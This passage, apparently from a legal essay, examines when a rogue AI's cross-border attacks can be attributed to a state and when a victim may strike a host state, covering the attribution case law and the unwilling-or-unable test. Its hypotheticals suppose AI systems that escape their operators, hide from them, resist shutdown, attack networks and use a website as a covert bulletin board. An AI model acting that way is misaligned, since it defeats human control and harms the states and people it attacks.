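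Scholars have proposed a standard of care for AI that starts from good faith and objective reasonableness. A state would have to train the system on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions and review whether the weapon can comply with the law of war. They would add checks such as demanding very high confidence in the system's performance, hiring friendly hackers to attack it and running it against a hostile AI. If governments think these checks go beyond what reasonableness requires, the scholars propose a higher "abundance of caution" standard that includes them.

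On that standard, the state with the flawed drones would probably be responsible, since thorough testing should have exposed the fault. In the poisoned case, if the rival corrupted the data before the state's tests, the tests should have caught the problem. If the rival hacked the drones afterwards, the state could argue that it took proper care or that events were beyond its control (*force majeure*). The rival might itself have caused an unlawful use of force if it could foresee that the drones would fire. In the competitive case, both states probably acted unreasonably, because so many countries now use such drones that the two should have expected theirs to meet.

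These scholars assume that a government deliberately put a weapon into service. Their standard is harder to apply to an escaped military prototype, although a state that ran a capable hacking system on a network with an open path to the internet would struggle to show that it had acted reasonably. The standard does not make a host state responsible for a system it never fielded.

### A private firm working for the state

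A state contract does not by itself make a company's acts those of the state. If a firm sells a model to the defence ministry and the ministry runs it, Article 4 applies to the ministry. If the firm runs the model itself under a law that empowers it to block or disrupt hostile networks, Article 5 probably applies, and Article 7 covers the firm when it exceeds that authority. A research grant or an order for office software meets neither test.

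That leaves Article 8 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which covers only a "person or group of persons" acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying out the conduct. The leading case on control is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had financed, trained, armed and organised the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and Nicaragua wanted the Court to hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses.

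In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice considered two ways to attribute the contras' acts to the United States. The first was to equate the contras with an American state organ, which required that they depend completely on the United States and act under its control. The Court found the evidence for this insufficient. The second was to attribute particular abuses, which required Nicaragua to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place. The Court held that even general control over a highly dependent force was not enough without further evidence, in a passage reproduced in the case-law collection of IHRDA, an African human rights institute. *Determining U.S. Responsibility for Contra Operations Under International Law*, a journal article, calls it somewhat questionable to find operational control unproven after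 establishing that the United States had largely financed, equipped and organised the force.

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in 1999. To decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, its judges asked whether Belgrade had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. Belgrade had to do more than supply money and equipment. It also had to help plan and supervise military operations, but the judges did not need proof that it had ordered each one. They expressly disagreed with the Nicaragua approach. In its commentary, excerpted in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, the Commission played down the conflict, noting that the tribunal dealt with the criminal responsibility of individuals and faced different facts. In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice kept effective control as the test for state responsibility.

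Either test is hard to meet when an AI has escaped control. The victim state proves that the AI is rogue by showing that it ignored its operators, hid from them and kept going after they tried to shut it down, but each of these facts is also evidence that no state had effective control of the operation. The overall control test seems easier to meet, because a state that planned the AI's mission and supervised it for months might have had overall control of the whole programme. But the Yugoslavia tribunal applied that test to organised military groups with a chain of command, and a government can hardly be supervising an AI that has stopped reporting to it.

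Nayak and colleagues say that autonomy changes the analysis under Article 8 no more than it does under Article 4. They are right about Article 4, but this seems too quick for Article 8, where the victim state has to prove control over the conduct. The victim state could argue that the other state controlled the firm's staff, and that the staff's decision to launch the AI is the relevant conduct. That argument works if officials directed the launch and the attack was part of the plan. It probably fails if a ministry hires a firm to test the country's own power grid and the AI jumps to a neighbour's. According to the Commission's commentary on Article 8, a state that gives lawful instructions to people outside its organs does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully.

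### Hosting, supplying and sending

A rogue AI's acts don't count as the host state's acts merely because the data center is in that state's territory. The host did not deploy the AI, empower it or direct it. This is true whether the host cooperates, lacks the means to stop the AI or doesn't know it is there. It is also true, at first, of a host that shelters the AI, although that host's failure to act may itself be a breach of international law.

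The victim state might instead argue that hosting the AI is itself an armed attack by the host. Under Article 3(g) of the UN General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression, a state commits aggression by "sending" armed bands that carry out sufficiently grave acts of force, or by its "substantial involvement therein". In the Nicaragua case, the Court treated this as customary law and accepted that a state can commit an armed attack by sending irregular fighters. But it held that giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may be an unlawful use of force or an unlawful intervention. Judge Robert Jennings, who dissented, thought the majority went much too far in holding that providing arms along with other support is not an armed attack.

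Electricity, processors and a network connection look a lot like logistical support. A lawyer for the victim state would argue that they are more than that, because guerrillas who lose their supplies can still fight with what they carry, while an AI without processors can do nothing. This difference shows how much the AI needs the host, but not that the host sent the AI anywhere, and "armed bands" in 1974 meant people. Article 3(g) fits better if officials deliberately release copies of the AI into the victim's networks, but Article 4 would already cover their conduct.

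### When shelter becomes adoption

Unlike the other routes, Article 11 lets a state adopt conduct that it neither ordered nor controlled, which matters for a rogue AI. The article also refers only to "conduct", while Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", so the victim state has less need to argue about what kind of thing the AI is. The approval has to come from people who can commit the state.

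The model for this question is the International Court of Justice's 1980 judgment on the Tehran hostage crisis, *Diplomatic and Consular Staff*. On November 4, 1979, militants overran the American embassy in about three hours, and no Iranian police or soldiers intervened. Three days earlier, Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, had urged students to expand their attacks against the United States. The Court held that this call was too general to authorise the seizure, and that his reported congratulations on the evening of the attack did not make it official. At that stage, Iran was responsible only for its own failure to protect the embassy.

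Officials from many branches of the Iranian government then endorsed the occupation. Khomeini told militants to leave the Iraqi consulate in Kermanshah, which they had also invaded, but gave no such order at the American embassy. On November 17 he decreed that the embassy and the hostages would stay as they were until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. The Court held that this official approval and the decision to prolong the occupation turned the continuing occupation into an act of Iran and the militants into its agents.

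On that reasoning, a host that shelters an AI adopts its attacks when the government approves of them and decides to keep them going for its own purposes. Indifference is not enough, even if it lasts for months. A minister's remark that the victim state deserved the attacks is not enough either, because the Commission's commentary distinguishes adoption from mere support or endorsement. A president's announcement that the servers will stay on until the victim state lifts its sanctions would be very close to the November 17 decree.

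A host state's secret use of the AI is harder to classify. Suppose the AI steals files from the victim state's ministries, and the host's intelligence service finds and reads them. The host has benefited from the theft but has not yet adopted it. If the service then stops the operator from shutting down the servers, in order to keep the files coming, a court could infer adoption from that conduct, as the commentary allows. Proof would be the main problem, since the decision would be secret. Once the service starts choosing the targets, the AI is no longer rogue in those attacks. The service's officers are conducting them, so Article 4 applies.

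Adoption makes an AI's conduct the state's own only "to the extent" that the state accepts it as such. A host that adopts the theft of files has not necessarily adopted a later attack on a hospital. The Tehran judgment did not make the original seizure Iran's act, so a host that adopts the attacks in June may not be responsible for what the AI did in April. But the Commission thought there was good reason to apply an adoption retroactively if it was clear and unqualified.

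Khomeini could probably have ended the occupation in Tehran with an order, as the events at Kermanshah suggest. A host government, however, may boast about an AI that it cannot control. Article 11 does not require control, so the boast could make the host responsible for attacks it has no power to direct. A sensible victim state would check whether the host controls the AI before treating the host as its attacker.

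### Blaming the wrong state

The developer's state, the host state and the country that the attack seems to come from can be three different countries. For example, a company in one country might build the model, a customer might run it in a second, and the AI might send its traffic through hacked university computers in a third. The victim state would at first see only the university in its network logs. The OpenAI agents that used a German website as a bulletin board would have left traces pointing to Germany, though Germany had nothing to do with them.

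Better technical analysis can introduce new errors. Investigators may recognise a model from the way it writes code and name its developer, but someone else may be running it. If anyone can download the weights, the developer's identity is very weak evidence of who is running the model. Even a correct finding that an American company built and ran the system would not make the system's acts those of the United States. The most useful evidence is often the data center's customer and access records, which the victim state may be unable to get without the host's help. A system may also belong to one state but misbehave because another state poisoned it.

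International law has no single standard of proof for attributing an act to a state, but the International Court of Justice has usually required more than suspicion. In the Tehran case, it would not treat the first assault as Iran's without evidence of "requisite certainty". In *Oil Platforms*, it placed the burden of proof on the United States, which was claiming self-defence. The United States showed that mines found near one damaged warship had serial numbers matching those on Iranian mines, but the Court called this highly suggestive, not conclusive. For charges of exceptional gravity, the Court has required fully conclusive evidence, as in Bosnia's genocide case.

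In 2015, a UN group of government experts agreed that signs a cyber operation came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. They also said that governments should substantiate their accusations. Nayak and colleagues want a rule that would exclude claims based on secret evidence the accused state cannot test, though they leave the details to later work. Governments usually object that disclosing such evidence would expose their intelligence sources.

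A victim state that bombs the wrong country might plead an honest mistake. The *Tallinn Manual* experts would judge its decision on the information it had at the time. Milanovic's narrower version of the excuse covers only split-second reactions, so it would not cover a missile strike planned over several days. The victim state would at least have to explain why it could not have asked the host for the customer records first.

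A victim state may correctly identify the state responsible for an AI's attacks and still lack the right to strike the data center hosting it. If the AI belongs to the army of the developer's state and has moved to a data center abroad, its attacks may be attributable to that state but not to the host state. The right of self-defence against the developer's state does not by itself permit a strike on the host state's territory.

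## What the unwilling-or-unable test requires and where it comes from

A victim state that cannot treat the host as its attacker may fall back on the unwilling-or-unable test. The fullest account of the test is *Unwilling or Unable* (2012) by Ashley Deeks, a former State Department lawyer. It begins with the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011. The United States neither obtained Pakistan's consent nor warned it in advance, and Pakistan objected. Barack Obama had said as a presidential candidate that the United States should strike al-Qaeda's leaders if Pakistan was "unwilling or unable" to do so. Deeks found that governments had relied on this idea for more than a century, but that almost nobody had explained what it required.

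### The conditions, in order

A victim state that relies on the test has to satisfy five conditions.

1. A non-state actor has carried out an armed attack on it or is about to.
2. The actor is operating from another state.
3. That state has not consented to the use of force on its territory.
4. That state is unwilling or unable to stop the attacks itself.
5. The victim state's force is necessary, proportionate and timely, and it is aimed at the non-state actor.

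The fourth condition is met if the host is either unwilling or unable to deal with the threat, so the host can block a strike only if it is both willing and able.

Deeks treats this condition as part of necessity. A state under attack by another state has to consider whether diplomacy or sanctions would work before it uses force. If the attacker is a group in a third country, the victim must also consider whether the host's own police or army could stop the group. On this account, the test narrows a right of self-defence that the victim already has. Lawyers who think that only a state can commit an armed attack will reject the argument at the first condition, however badly the host has behaved.

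The victim state usually decides whether the test is met, because Article 51 lets it act before the Security Council does. Other governments judge that decision afterwards. Deeks adds that some victims have time to go to the Council first, and that the Council can move fast when its members agree. The Council condemned Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait the same day.

### The burning of the *Caroline*

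In 1837 Canadian rebels were attacking British forces in Canada from American soil. They crossed the Niagara River on a steamer called the *Caroline*, which British troops set on fire and destroyed. The United States protested, and the two governments were still exchanging letters about it in 1842.

Lawyers mostly remember the correspondence for the standard of urgency set by Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, who wanted Britain to show a need for self-defence that left "no moment for deliberation". According to the lawyer Abraham Sofaer, whose history Deeks follows, both governments accepted that a state could act to prevent an attack when this was necessary. They disagreed over whether the United States was already doing enough to stop the rebels, and that disagreement matters more here than Webster's standard.

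Britain said that its protests had achieved nothing. Its lieutenant governor had told New York's governor about the *Caroline* and received no reply, and an American militia regiment had looked on while someone fired at the British side from an American island. The United States answered that it had laws against private military expeditions and was trying to enforce them, and that neither country could keep an efficient force on every mile of such a long frontier. The British complaint about the militia resembles a claim of unwillingness, while the American point about the frontier concerns how much a host state must be able to do to count as able.

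The incident is a fairly close precedent for modern cases, since the attackers were private people and the two countries were at peace. Its age weakens it, because no general treaty in 1837 prohibited states from using force, as Article 2(4) of the Charter now does, so the British argument was much easier to make.

### Neutral territory in wartime

Deeks traces the test to the law of neutrality, which governs relations between states at war (belligerents) and states that stay out. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, belligerents may not move troops or munitions across neutral territory, and a neutral state must not let them. The neutral state may have to use force to keep them out, but it is only required to exercise due diligence.

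If the other belligerent is still in danger, many writers hold that it can attack its enemy on neutral soil. No treaty grants this right. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel defended a version of it in 1758, writing that a neighbour who lets a beaten army shelter and prepare a new attack "warrants me in pursuing them into his territory". American, Canadian and British military manuals recognise the right too.

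The *San Remo Manual*, a 1995 restatement of the law of naval warfare by independent experts, contains the most careful formulation, which Britain's 2004 military manual followed on this point. If a neutral fails to end a violation of its waters, the opposing belligerent must notify it and allow it a reasonable time to do so. The belligerent may use force only if the violation seriously and immediately threatens its security and no feasible and timely alternative exists, and then only as much as is strictly necessary. In 1940, before raiding the *Altmark*, a German ship carrying British prisoners through Norwegian waters, Britain similarly invited Norway to bring the ship into Bergen and investigate.

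### The Benghazi strike

The neutrality rule tightly restricts even a country fighting off an invasion, as a recent case shows. IBTimes UK's *Ukraine's War Reaches Libya as Drone Strike Sinks Russian Warship* (2026) reports that Ukraine used naval drones to attack the Russian warship *Merkury* at the naval base in Benghazi on November 22, 2026. Ukraine said it had sunk the ship, and satellite images showed it capsized. Libya has two rival governments. The eastern one, which holds Benghazi, said the ship had docked to refuel and resupply under a cooperation agreement with Russia. The internationally recognised government, in Tripoli, does not control the port.

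Both governments condemned the attack. Tripoli's foreign ministry said the war gave neither side the right to conduct military operations on Libyan territory or in Libyan waters, according to Arab News' *Could divided Libya become a new front in the Russia-Ukraine war?*. Ukraine replied that it was exercising its right of self-defence and that the warship was a legitimate military target, according to Trachuk's *Attack on the "Mercury" Corvette in Libya*. That reply addresses the use of force against Russia, but it doesn't explain why Libya had to accept an attack in its port.

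Most of the lawyers who commented thought that Ukraine had broken the law. Schmitt and McLaughlin (2026), in *Sinking a Warship in a Neutral Port*, conclude that the attack violated the law of neutrality and would have done so anywhere in Libya's internal waters or territorial sea. James Kraska of the US Naval War College took the same view in an interview with Politico, as summarised by a Ukrainian news site (Головне в Україні, *Politico*). A belligerent's warship may usually stay in a neutral port for only 24 hours, with exceptions for damage, repairs and bad weather, so Kraska suggested that Ukraine could argue the *Merkury* had overstayed. But he said this would raise the question of whether Kyiv had taken the matter up with the Libyan authorities.

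Johannes Peters, a maritime security specialist at Kiel University, was more sympathetic to Ukraine. He told Schneider in *Darf Kiew russische Kriegsschiffe in Libyen angreifen?* that Ukraine had not directly violated Libya's sovereignty because the recognised government does not control Benghazi. This argument is weak as it stands, because a state keeps its rights over a city that rebels or rivals have taken, and the government in Tripoli did object.

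His facts would help Ukraine more as evidence under the unwilling-or-unable rule. The eastern administration had agreed to supply the ship, and Tripoli could not have expelled it. Ukraine would still have to meet the San Remo conditions, including notice to Libya and a serious and immediate threat. It would be hard to show that a warship refuelling more than 2,400 kilometres from the front posed such a threat.

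### Heller's objection

The Benghazi dispute concerned a warship belonging to a state at war. To extend the neutrality rule to armed groups, Deeks points out that Britain and the United States passed laws prohibiting private people from launching military expeditions against friendly countries, in peacetime as well as in war. She thinks these laws carried the rule over to non-state actors. She also argues that the interests are alike, because neutral states and host states both want to keep fighting off their territory, and belligerents and victim states both want the attacks to stop.

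The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller responded to a draft of Deeks's article in *Ashley Deeks' Problematic Defense of the "Unwilling or Unable" Test*, published on Opinio Juris. He argues that neutrality law applies only to armed conflicts between states, or to civil wars in which the rebels have been recognized as belligerents, so it does not govern a strike on a terrorist group. Deeks concedes that neutrality law "does not directly govern uses of force between states and nonstate actors" and claims only an analogy. Heller argues that an analogy may be a reason for states to adopt the test, but is not evidence that they have.

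Heller doesn't think the British and American laws fill the gap either. A customary rule needs both a general practice and *opinio juris*, states' belief that the law requires or permits what they do. He argues that the two countries extended their neutrality laws to peacetime by political choice, and he quotes an American attorney general who said in 1895 that the laws went beyond the country's obligations as a neutral. He also notes that the neutrality rule predates the Charter's ban on force.

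Deeks also concedes in a footnote that she found no case in which a state clearly said it followed the test out of legal obligation. She found none in which a state had rejected it, either. She thinks the test may have become customary law anyway, because states often cite it as if it bound them. Heller considers the footnote fatal to her claim that the test is already part of international law.

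One reader commented under the Opinio Juris post that Heller was demanding proof of the wrong thing. The reader argued that Article 51 already preserves a right of self-defence, so state practice only has to show how far that right extends. On this view, the test does not need a separate basis in customary law.

Heller is right about neutrality law, as Deeks's own wording confirms. The remaining dispute is whether Article 51 covers attacks by armed groups. If it does, the test limits an existing right and needs less proof. Otherwise, the test is a new exception to the ban on force, and its supporters have to show that states have accepted it.

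### Claims by governments since 1945

Without neutrality law, the test depends mostly on what governments have said when they used force abroad. Deeks lists 39 cases between 1817 and 2011 in which a state used force on another state's territory without consent, in response to attacks mainly by a non-state group or a third state. By her count, the state using force invoked the test or something close to it in ten.

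Terranova's history of the doctrine in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* starts with South Africa, whose foreign minister in 1980 defended "protective action" against South West Africa People's Organisation fighters operating from Zambia. She counts this as an invocation of the doctrine, explicit or implied. Deeks's list includes South African raids into Angola in the same period but does not mark them as invoking the test, so South Africa is a doubtful precedent.

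In 1981 Israel told the Security Council, referring to the Palestine Liberation Organization in Lebanon, that if a state is "unwilling or unable" to prevent attacks from its territory, the state under attack may take all necessary measures in its own defence. But two years earlier it had said that such host states should be prepared for "reprisals", a word that suggests punishment more than defence.

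Turkey used the phrase in 1996 about Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq. It said it could not ask Iraq to act, because Baghdad had no authority in the area. The United States relied on the idea in 1998, when it fired missiles at al-Qaeda targets in Sudan and Afghanistan after what it called repeated efforts to persuade the authorities there to act. State Department lawyers restated the test in 2006 and 2010.

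A government that accepts the test for itself may reject another government's use of it. When Russia bombed Chechen fighters in Georgia in 2002, claiming that Georgia could not or would not stop them, the United States, which had begun a programme to train and equip Georgia's forces a few months earlier, criticised the bombing. Such disputes arise easily and are hard to settle when nobody has said how a victim state should decide whether another state is unwilling or unable to act.

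### What the victim state has to check

Deeks tries to answer that question. She draws on states' explanations for using force to derive five things a victim state should do before it strikes.

- **Seek consent or cooperation.** Under a 1984 agreement with Iraq, Turkey could pursue Kurdish rebels across the border. Acting together also gives both governments better information and makes an accidental clash between their armies less likely.
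- **Ask the host to act, and allow it time.** How much time is reasonable depends on how soon the next attack may come. The victim may skip the request if it has very strong reason to think that the host would warn the group, which was the American worry about Pakistan in 2011. Hostility alone is not enough, since the United States asked even the Taliban to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders in 2001.
- **Assess the host's control and capacity.** When American forces entered Cambodia in 1970 to attack North Vietnamese bases, the State Department said that they were operating only where Cambodian authority had disappeared. Cambodia's former ruler, Prince Sihanouk, had admitted that he could not remove the North Vietnamese.
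- **Assess the means that the host proposes.** Deeks imagines a thousand well-armed rebels in Bulgaria attacking Macedonia. Bulgaria offers to send police, and Macedonia thinks that only the army will do. Macedonia should judge the plan as a reasonable state would, without expecting Bulgaria to catch every last rebel. If in doubt, it should accept the plan and think again if it fails.
- **Weigh past dealings.** If the host ignored earlier warnings about the same group, the victim may expect it to do so again. A change of government or a stronger army can make that history a poor guide, and the victim should make a new request anyway.

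The seriousness of the threat affects all five. A victim can demand more of the host if the group is large and sophisticated and may attack again within days.

Deeks drew these factors mostly from statements by states that had used force, and she admits that this biases them towards victim states. She also leaves the victim state to weigh them. She says only that something like "clear and convincing evidence" might be the right standard of proof.

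Her worked example shows how much can remain uncertain after a state has checked everything. In March 2008 Colombia bombed a camp just inside Ecuador, without first asking Ecuador to act, and killed Raúl Reyes, the second-in-command of the rebel group FARC. Ecuador said it had destroyed 47 FARC camps in 2007, but it did not appear to have captured anyone in them. Its army took six hours to reach the bombed camp and had last patrolled there a year earlier. Files from the camp suggested links between FARC and Ecuador's government, which would help explain why Colombia gave no warning, but Colombia found the files only after the attack.

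Deeks calls it a close case. She thinks Colombia could have defended the raid much better if it had been able to show that it suspected those links beforehand. The Organization of American States condemned the raid in a resolution that did not mention self-defence.

### Bethlehem's principles

Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published a different kind of guide in the same year, a set of sixteen principles. In *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State's Right of Self-Defense*, Bethlehem (2012) observes that governments had been debating the subject among themselves, largely out of public view, while academics debated it in journals. He published them on his own responsibility, but after detailed discussions with government and military lawyers from several states with operational experience (Wilmshurst and Wood, 2013). The principles are evidence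 of how some officials think, but no government has to follow them.

Under the principles, a state may defend itself against an actual or imminent armed attack by a non-state actor. Force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. The state must normally seek the host state's consent in good faith and obtain it before using force.

Bethlehem then allows two exceptions. A victim state may act without the host's consent if it has a reasonable and objective basis for concluding either that the host is colluding with the group or otherwise unwilling to restrain it, or that the host is unable to restrain it. In both cases, the victim state must have no other effective means reasonably available.

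Bethlehem is more permissive about timing. He expects the meaning of "imminent" to develop as new threats appear, and he would let a government find an attack imminent without knowing exactly where it will happen or what form it will take. This loosens the first condition of the test. A state acting against a vaguely defined future attack will often have no recent attack to show the host, and the host will find it harder to know what it must prevent.

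### Why "unwilling" and "unable" need separate arguments

Bethlehem was right to give each exception its own principle, because the case for using force against the wishes of an unwilling host differs from the case for using it when the host is unable to act.

An unwilling host could stop the attacks but chooses not to, and is usually at fault. The UN General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations says that states must not acquiesce in organised activity on their territory aimed at terrorist acts in another state. Breaking this rule doesn't by itself open a host to attack, but it weakens the host's complaint that it is being harmed by somebody else's dispute. Under Bethlehem's principles, a host's responsibility for helping a group can also affect what force is necessary and proportionate, including force against the host itself.

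An unable host may have broken no rule, so the only argument for overriding its refusal is the victim's need, and nothing about the host's conduct justifies using force against its army or government. Deeks considers a rule that would let the victim strike only if the host had failed in its duty of due diligence, perhaps with a right to compensation for the victim. She rejects it because a victim would have to endure repeated attacks from a country whose police were trying hard but failing to stop them. Compensation would not help people who had already been killed, and many such hosts could not pay it.

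Terranova, by contrast, would drop "unable" from the test. She expects armed groups to obtain AI weapons that many governments, especially those of the poorest countries, cannot counter. If inability were enough to justify force, these countries would lose protection for their territory because they are poor. Her proposal is fairer to them, but it leaves the victim without a military remedy in the situation that worries Deeks.

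The conflict between them may arise less often than it seems. A host that cannot stop a group can usually invite somebody else to, and if it does, the victim has consent and does not need the test. A host that can do nothing itself and turns down every reasonable offer of help starts to look unwilling. The conflict remains when the host has a good reason to refuse, such as fear that the foreign troops will not leave, or has no authority over the area, as Turkey said of Iraq.

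A host state that doesn't know the group is there is neither unwilling nor unable to act against it. Deeks wants the victim state to ask the host to act first, partly because a host that has been asked is less likely to be inactive only out of ignorance. A victim that skips the request because it fears a leak risks using force when the host would have helped.

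## Whether states and courts accept the test

A host state that objects to a strike can argue that the unwilling-or-unable test is not law. No treaty contains it, and *The 'Unwilling or Unable' Test* (Corten, 2016) found that the International Court of Justice had never applied it. Its supporters therefore have to show either that governments have accepted it as a legal rule or that it follows from states' existing right of self-defence. Both arguments depend on whether a non-state actor can be the attacker under Article 51. The Court has come closer to answering that question than to ruling on the test.

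### What the International Court of Justice has said

In 2004 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on the barrier that Israel was building in the occupied West Bank. Israel had defended the barrier as a response to Palestinian attacks. The Court replied that Article 51 recognises self-defence "in the case of armed attack by one State against another State", and that Israel had not blamed the attacks on a foreign state. It also gave the narrower reason that Israel itself controlled the territory the attacks came from. This made the situation different from the one the Security Council had in mind after September 11, 2001, when it affirmed the right of self-defence in two resolutions on terrorism.

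Three judges disagreed with the first reason. Rosalyn Higgins wrote that nothing in the text of Article 51 limits it to attacks by states. She traced the limit to the Court's 1986 Nicaragua judgment and accepted it, with reservations, as existing law. Thomas Buergenthal thought the limit had no basis in the Charter and relied on the two resolutions. Pieter Kooijmans thought the resolutions introduced something new that the Court had not addressed, but he agreed with the result because the attacks came from inside occupied territory.

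A year later, in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, the Court had a better chance to settle the question. Uganda had sent troops deep into Congo and claimed to be defending itself against rebels based there. The Court found that the rebels' attacks were not attributable to Congo, so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. It then said it did not need to decide "whether and under what conditions" states may defend themselves "against large-scale attacks by irregular forces". It added that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem proportionate, so Uganda would probably have lost even if the Court had recognised such a right.

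Kooijmans and Bruno Simma thought the Court should have answered the question. Simma would have treated large-scale attacks by irregular forces as armed attacks even if no state was behind them. Kooijmans thought it unreasonable to deny a victim self-defence "merely because there is no attacker State". Both had in mind an area where the government had almost no authority, as in eastern Congo at the time. The situation is very different for a commercial data center that pays taxes and responds to a regulator, because the government there does have authority.

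Some national judges have gone further than the Court. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias 2025) cites two German decisions from 2019. The Federal Constitutional Court, ruling on Germany's part in the campaign against Islamic State, called it "at least tenable" to apply Article 51 to attacks by non-state actors. A higher administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia said that, given broad state practice, one could assume that the right of self-defence was no longer limited to attacks by states. Both passages concern who can be an attacker, and neither establishes when a victim state may override the host state's refusal.

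### The case for requiring attribution

On the strictest view, a victim state may use force in another country only if the attack is attributable to that country. The best argument for this view is that the force endangers the host's people and strikes territory protected by Article 2(4), so the host should lose that protection only through its own conduct. The attribution rules are also fairly well known, and a court can apply them to evidence after the event. Brunnée and Toope (2018), in *Self-Defence Against Non-State Actors*, argue that the unwilling-or-unable test permits military action over a host's failure to prevent harm, which used to justify only responses without force.

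The drafting history of the UN definition of aggression offers some support to critics of the test. Brunnée and Toope note that when the General Assembly adopted the definition in 1974, even the governments that wanted a broad one accepted that it should cover only attacks that a state directly supported.

The main objection to the strict view, which requires attribution to a state, is that it would leave many victims without a military remedy. Tsagourias tests the attribution rules on Hamas's attack on Israel of October 7, 2023. No available evidence showed that a state had instructed or effectively controlled Hamas. Reports that Iran's president congratulated Hamas's leader were not enough to show that Iran had adopted the attack as its own. Article 9 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers people who take over public functions when the authorities have collapsed, did not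 fit either, because Hamas had driven the Palestinian Authority out of Gaza. On the strict view, Israel could not have invoked self-defence, even though the attack killed about 1,200 people.

A looser version would treat a host as the attacker if it had "substantial involvement" in the attack, a phrase from the 1974 definition. Tsagourias argues that the drafters meant this to include complicity and even toleration, and that the International Court of Justice has read it so narrowly that it adds almost nothing. If he is right, a host that shelters a rogue AI might count as the attacker. The victim state could then claim self-defence against the host's government and army, whereas the unwilling-or-unable test only lets it act against the AI. States have generally preferred the more limited claim. In the 1990s, for example, Iran accused Iraq of training and funding Kurdish fighters but directed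 its attacks at the fighters.

### The case for the test, and for necessity alone

Supporters of the test argue from the victim's position. In a 2006 speech John Bellinger, then the US State Department's legal adviser, asked what a government should do if it has located the people planning to attack it and the state they are in will not or cannot act. It seems unreasonable to expect that government to wait for the next attack. The test also protects the host, since the victim must leave the matter to the host if the host can deal with it. The Dutch government endorsed the test in a 2015 reply to parliament.

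Deeks treats the test as part of the ordinary rule of necessity, and other lawyers think that rule already serves the same purpose. Noam Lubell, whom Brunnée and Toope quote, denies that the test gives states any new way to use force. The International Law Association, a body of academics and practitioners, took a similar position in 2018.

Relying on necessity alone can protect a host state better than the test does. If the victim state asks only whether the host is willing and able to act, it may stop looking for alternatives to force once the answer is no. Necessity also requires it to consider what others could do. If the AI's developer can still revoke the credentials the AI runs on, a strike is unnecessary even if the host is unwilling or unable to act.

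But necessity explains only when a victim may use force, not why a state that has attacked nobody must accept force on its territory. This is the main objection from supporters of attribution. The Czech defence ministry came close to answering it in 2015, when it said that a host unable to act must be prepared to limit its own sovereignty. That is the result the doctrine's supporters want, but the ministry's statement gives no legal reason for it.

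### Tsagourias's account

Nicholas Tsagourias, a professor at the University of Sheffield, argued in a December 2025 article that an armed attack is an event that gives rise to the right of self-defence, whoever the attacker is. He regards that right as a separate rule of equal standing with Article 2(4), not an exception to it. In his view, the fact that Article 2(4) binds only states therefore does not limit whose attacks a victim may repel.

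He also denies that self-defence is a sanction for breaking the ban on force. If it were, a group that the ban does not bind could never trigger the right to self-defence, and no state could act against an imminent attack, because the attacker would not yet have broken the ban.

On this account, the victim state's right of self-defence is a right against the attacker, which may be an armed group. The strike separately infringes the sovereignty of the host state, which is not the attacker. Tsagourias argues that Article 21 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses this infringement. He reads it as covering a defending state's incidental breaches of duties owed to any state, including one that had no part in the attack.

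His account differs from the attribution view because the victim never has to connect the attack to the host. Unlike the unwilling-or-unable test, it does not base the right to use force on the host's failure to meet its obligations, and he criticises the test for doing so. His account is closer to the necessity view. He sets necessity and proportionality aside without rejecting them, so a victim would still have to show that force was the only way to stop the attack, and the host's willingness to help would matter to that question.

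The excuse under Article 21 is the weakest part of Tsagourias's argument. The article covers only self-defence that conforms to the Charter, and the dispute is over whether the Charter allows force on the soil of an innocent state. Tsagourias acknowledges that the International Law Commission left open how Article 21 affects third states. He relies on the observation that host states usually complain of violated sovereignty and seldom allege a breach of the ban on force. But the International Law Association concluded that force inside another state falls under Article 2(4) of the Charter even if it is aimed only at a group there. If that is right, and if the ban on force is a peremptory norm (a rule from which no state may depart), Article 26 would rule out the excuse. Tsagourias answers that this status is not established for the ban as a whole, though many writers think it is.

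Of the four accounts, Tsagourias's is the most useful to a state under attack from a rogue AI, because under it, whether an attack has occurred doesn't depend on who carried it out. But he writes about states and armed groups, and he requires defensive force to be directed at the "author" of the attack. A government would still have to explain why software, unlike a burst dam, can be an author.

### The letters on Syria

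The largest body of evidence on governments' views of the test comes from the war against Islamic State. The United States began bombing the group in Syria in September 2014 without Syria's consent. In a letter of September 23, it told the Security Council that states must be able to defend themselves against a threat in another country whose government is "unwilling or unable" to keep attackers from using its territory. It said it was helping Iraq against cross-border attacks and also acting on its own behalf against an al-Qaeda unit in Syria.

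The test did not fit the facts in Syria especially well. Syria was itself fighting Islamic State and had asked other countries to help. Corten points out that the United States, for political reasons, never sought Syria's consent, which Ashley Deeks says a victim state should do first. The remaining argument was that Syria's army had not defeated the group, which would make a government "unable" even if it was fighting as hard as it could.

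Corten counts fifteen states that took part in the bombing of Syria by early 2016, of which only four (the United States, Canada, Australia and Turkey) explicitly invoked the test at the UN. Canada and Australia had been doubtful at first. Canada's foreign minister told parliament in October 2014 that Canada had no legal basis for acting in Syria, but five months later Canada sent the UN a letter adopting the American argument. Australia's prime minister had said that the legalities of operating inside Syria were "quite different" from those in Iraq. Corten infers that both governments changed their positions for political reasons. They may have, but they may also have sincerely changed their legal views, and the public record isn't enough to tell which happened.

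Britain wrote to the Security Council three times about its use of force in Syria without using the phrase "unwilling or unable", although its prime minister used it in parliament. France cited Article 51 in general terms. The Arab states that joined the bombing sent no letters reporting self-defence. Iraq, which the campaign was said to be defending, asked for help but did not mention Article 51.

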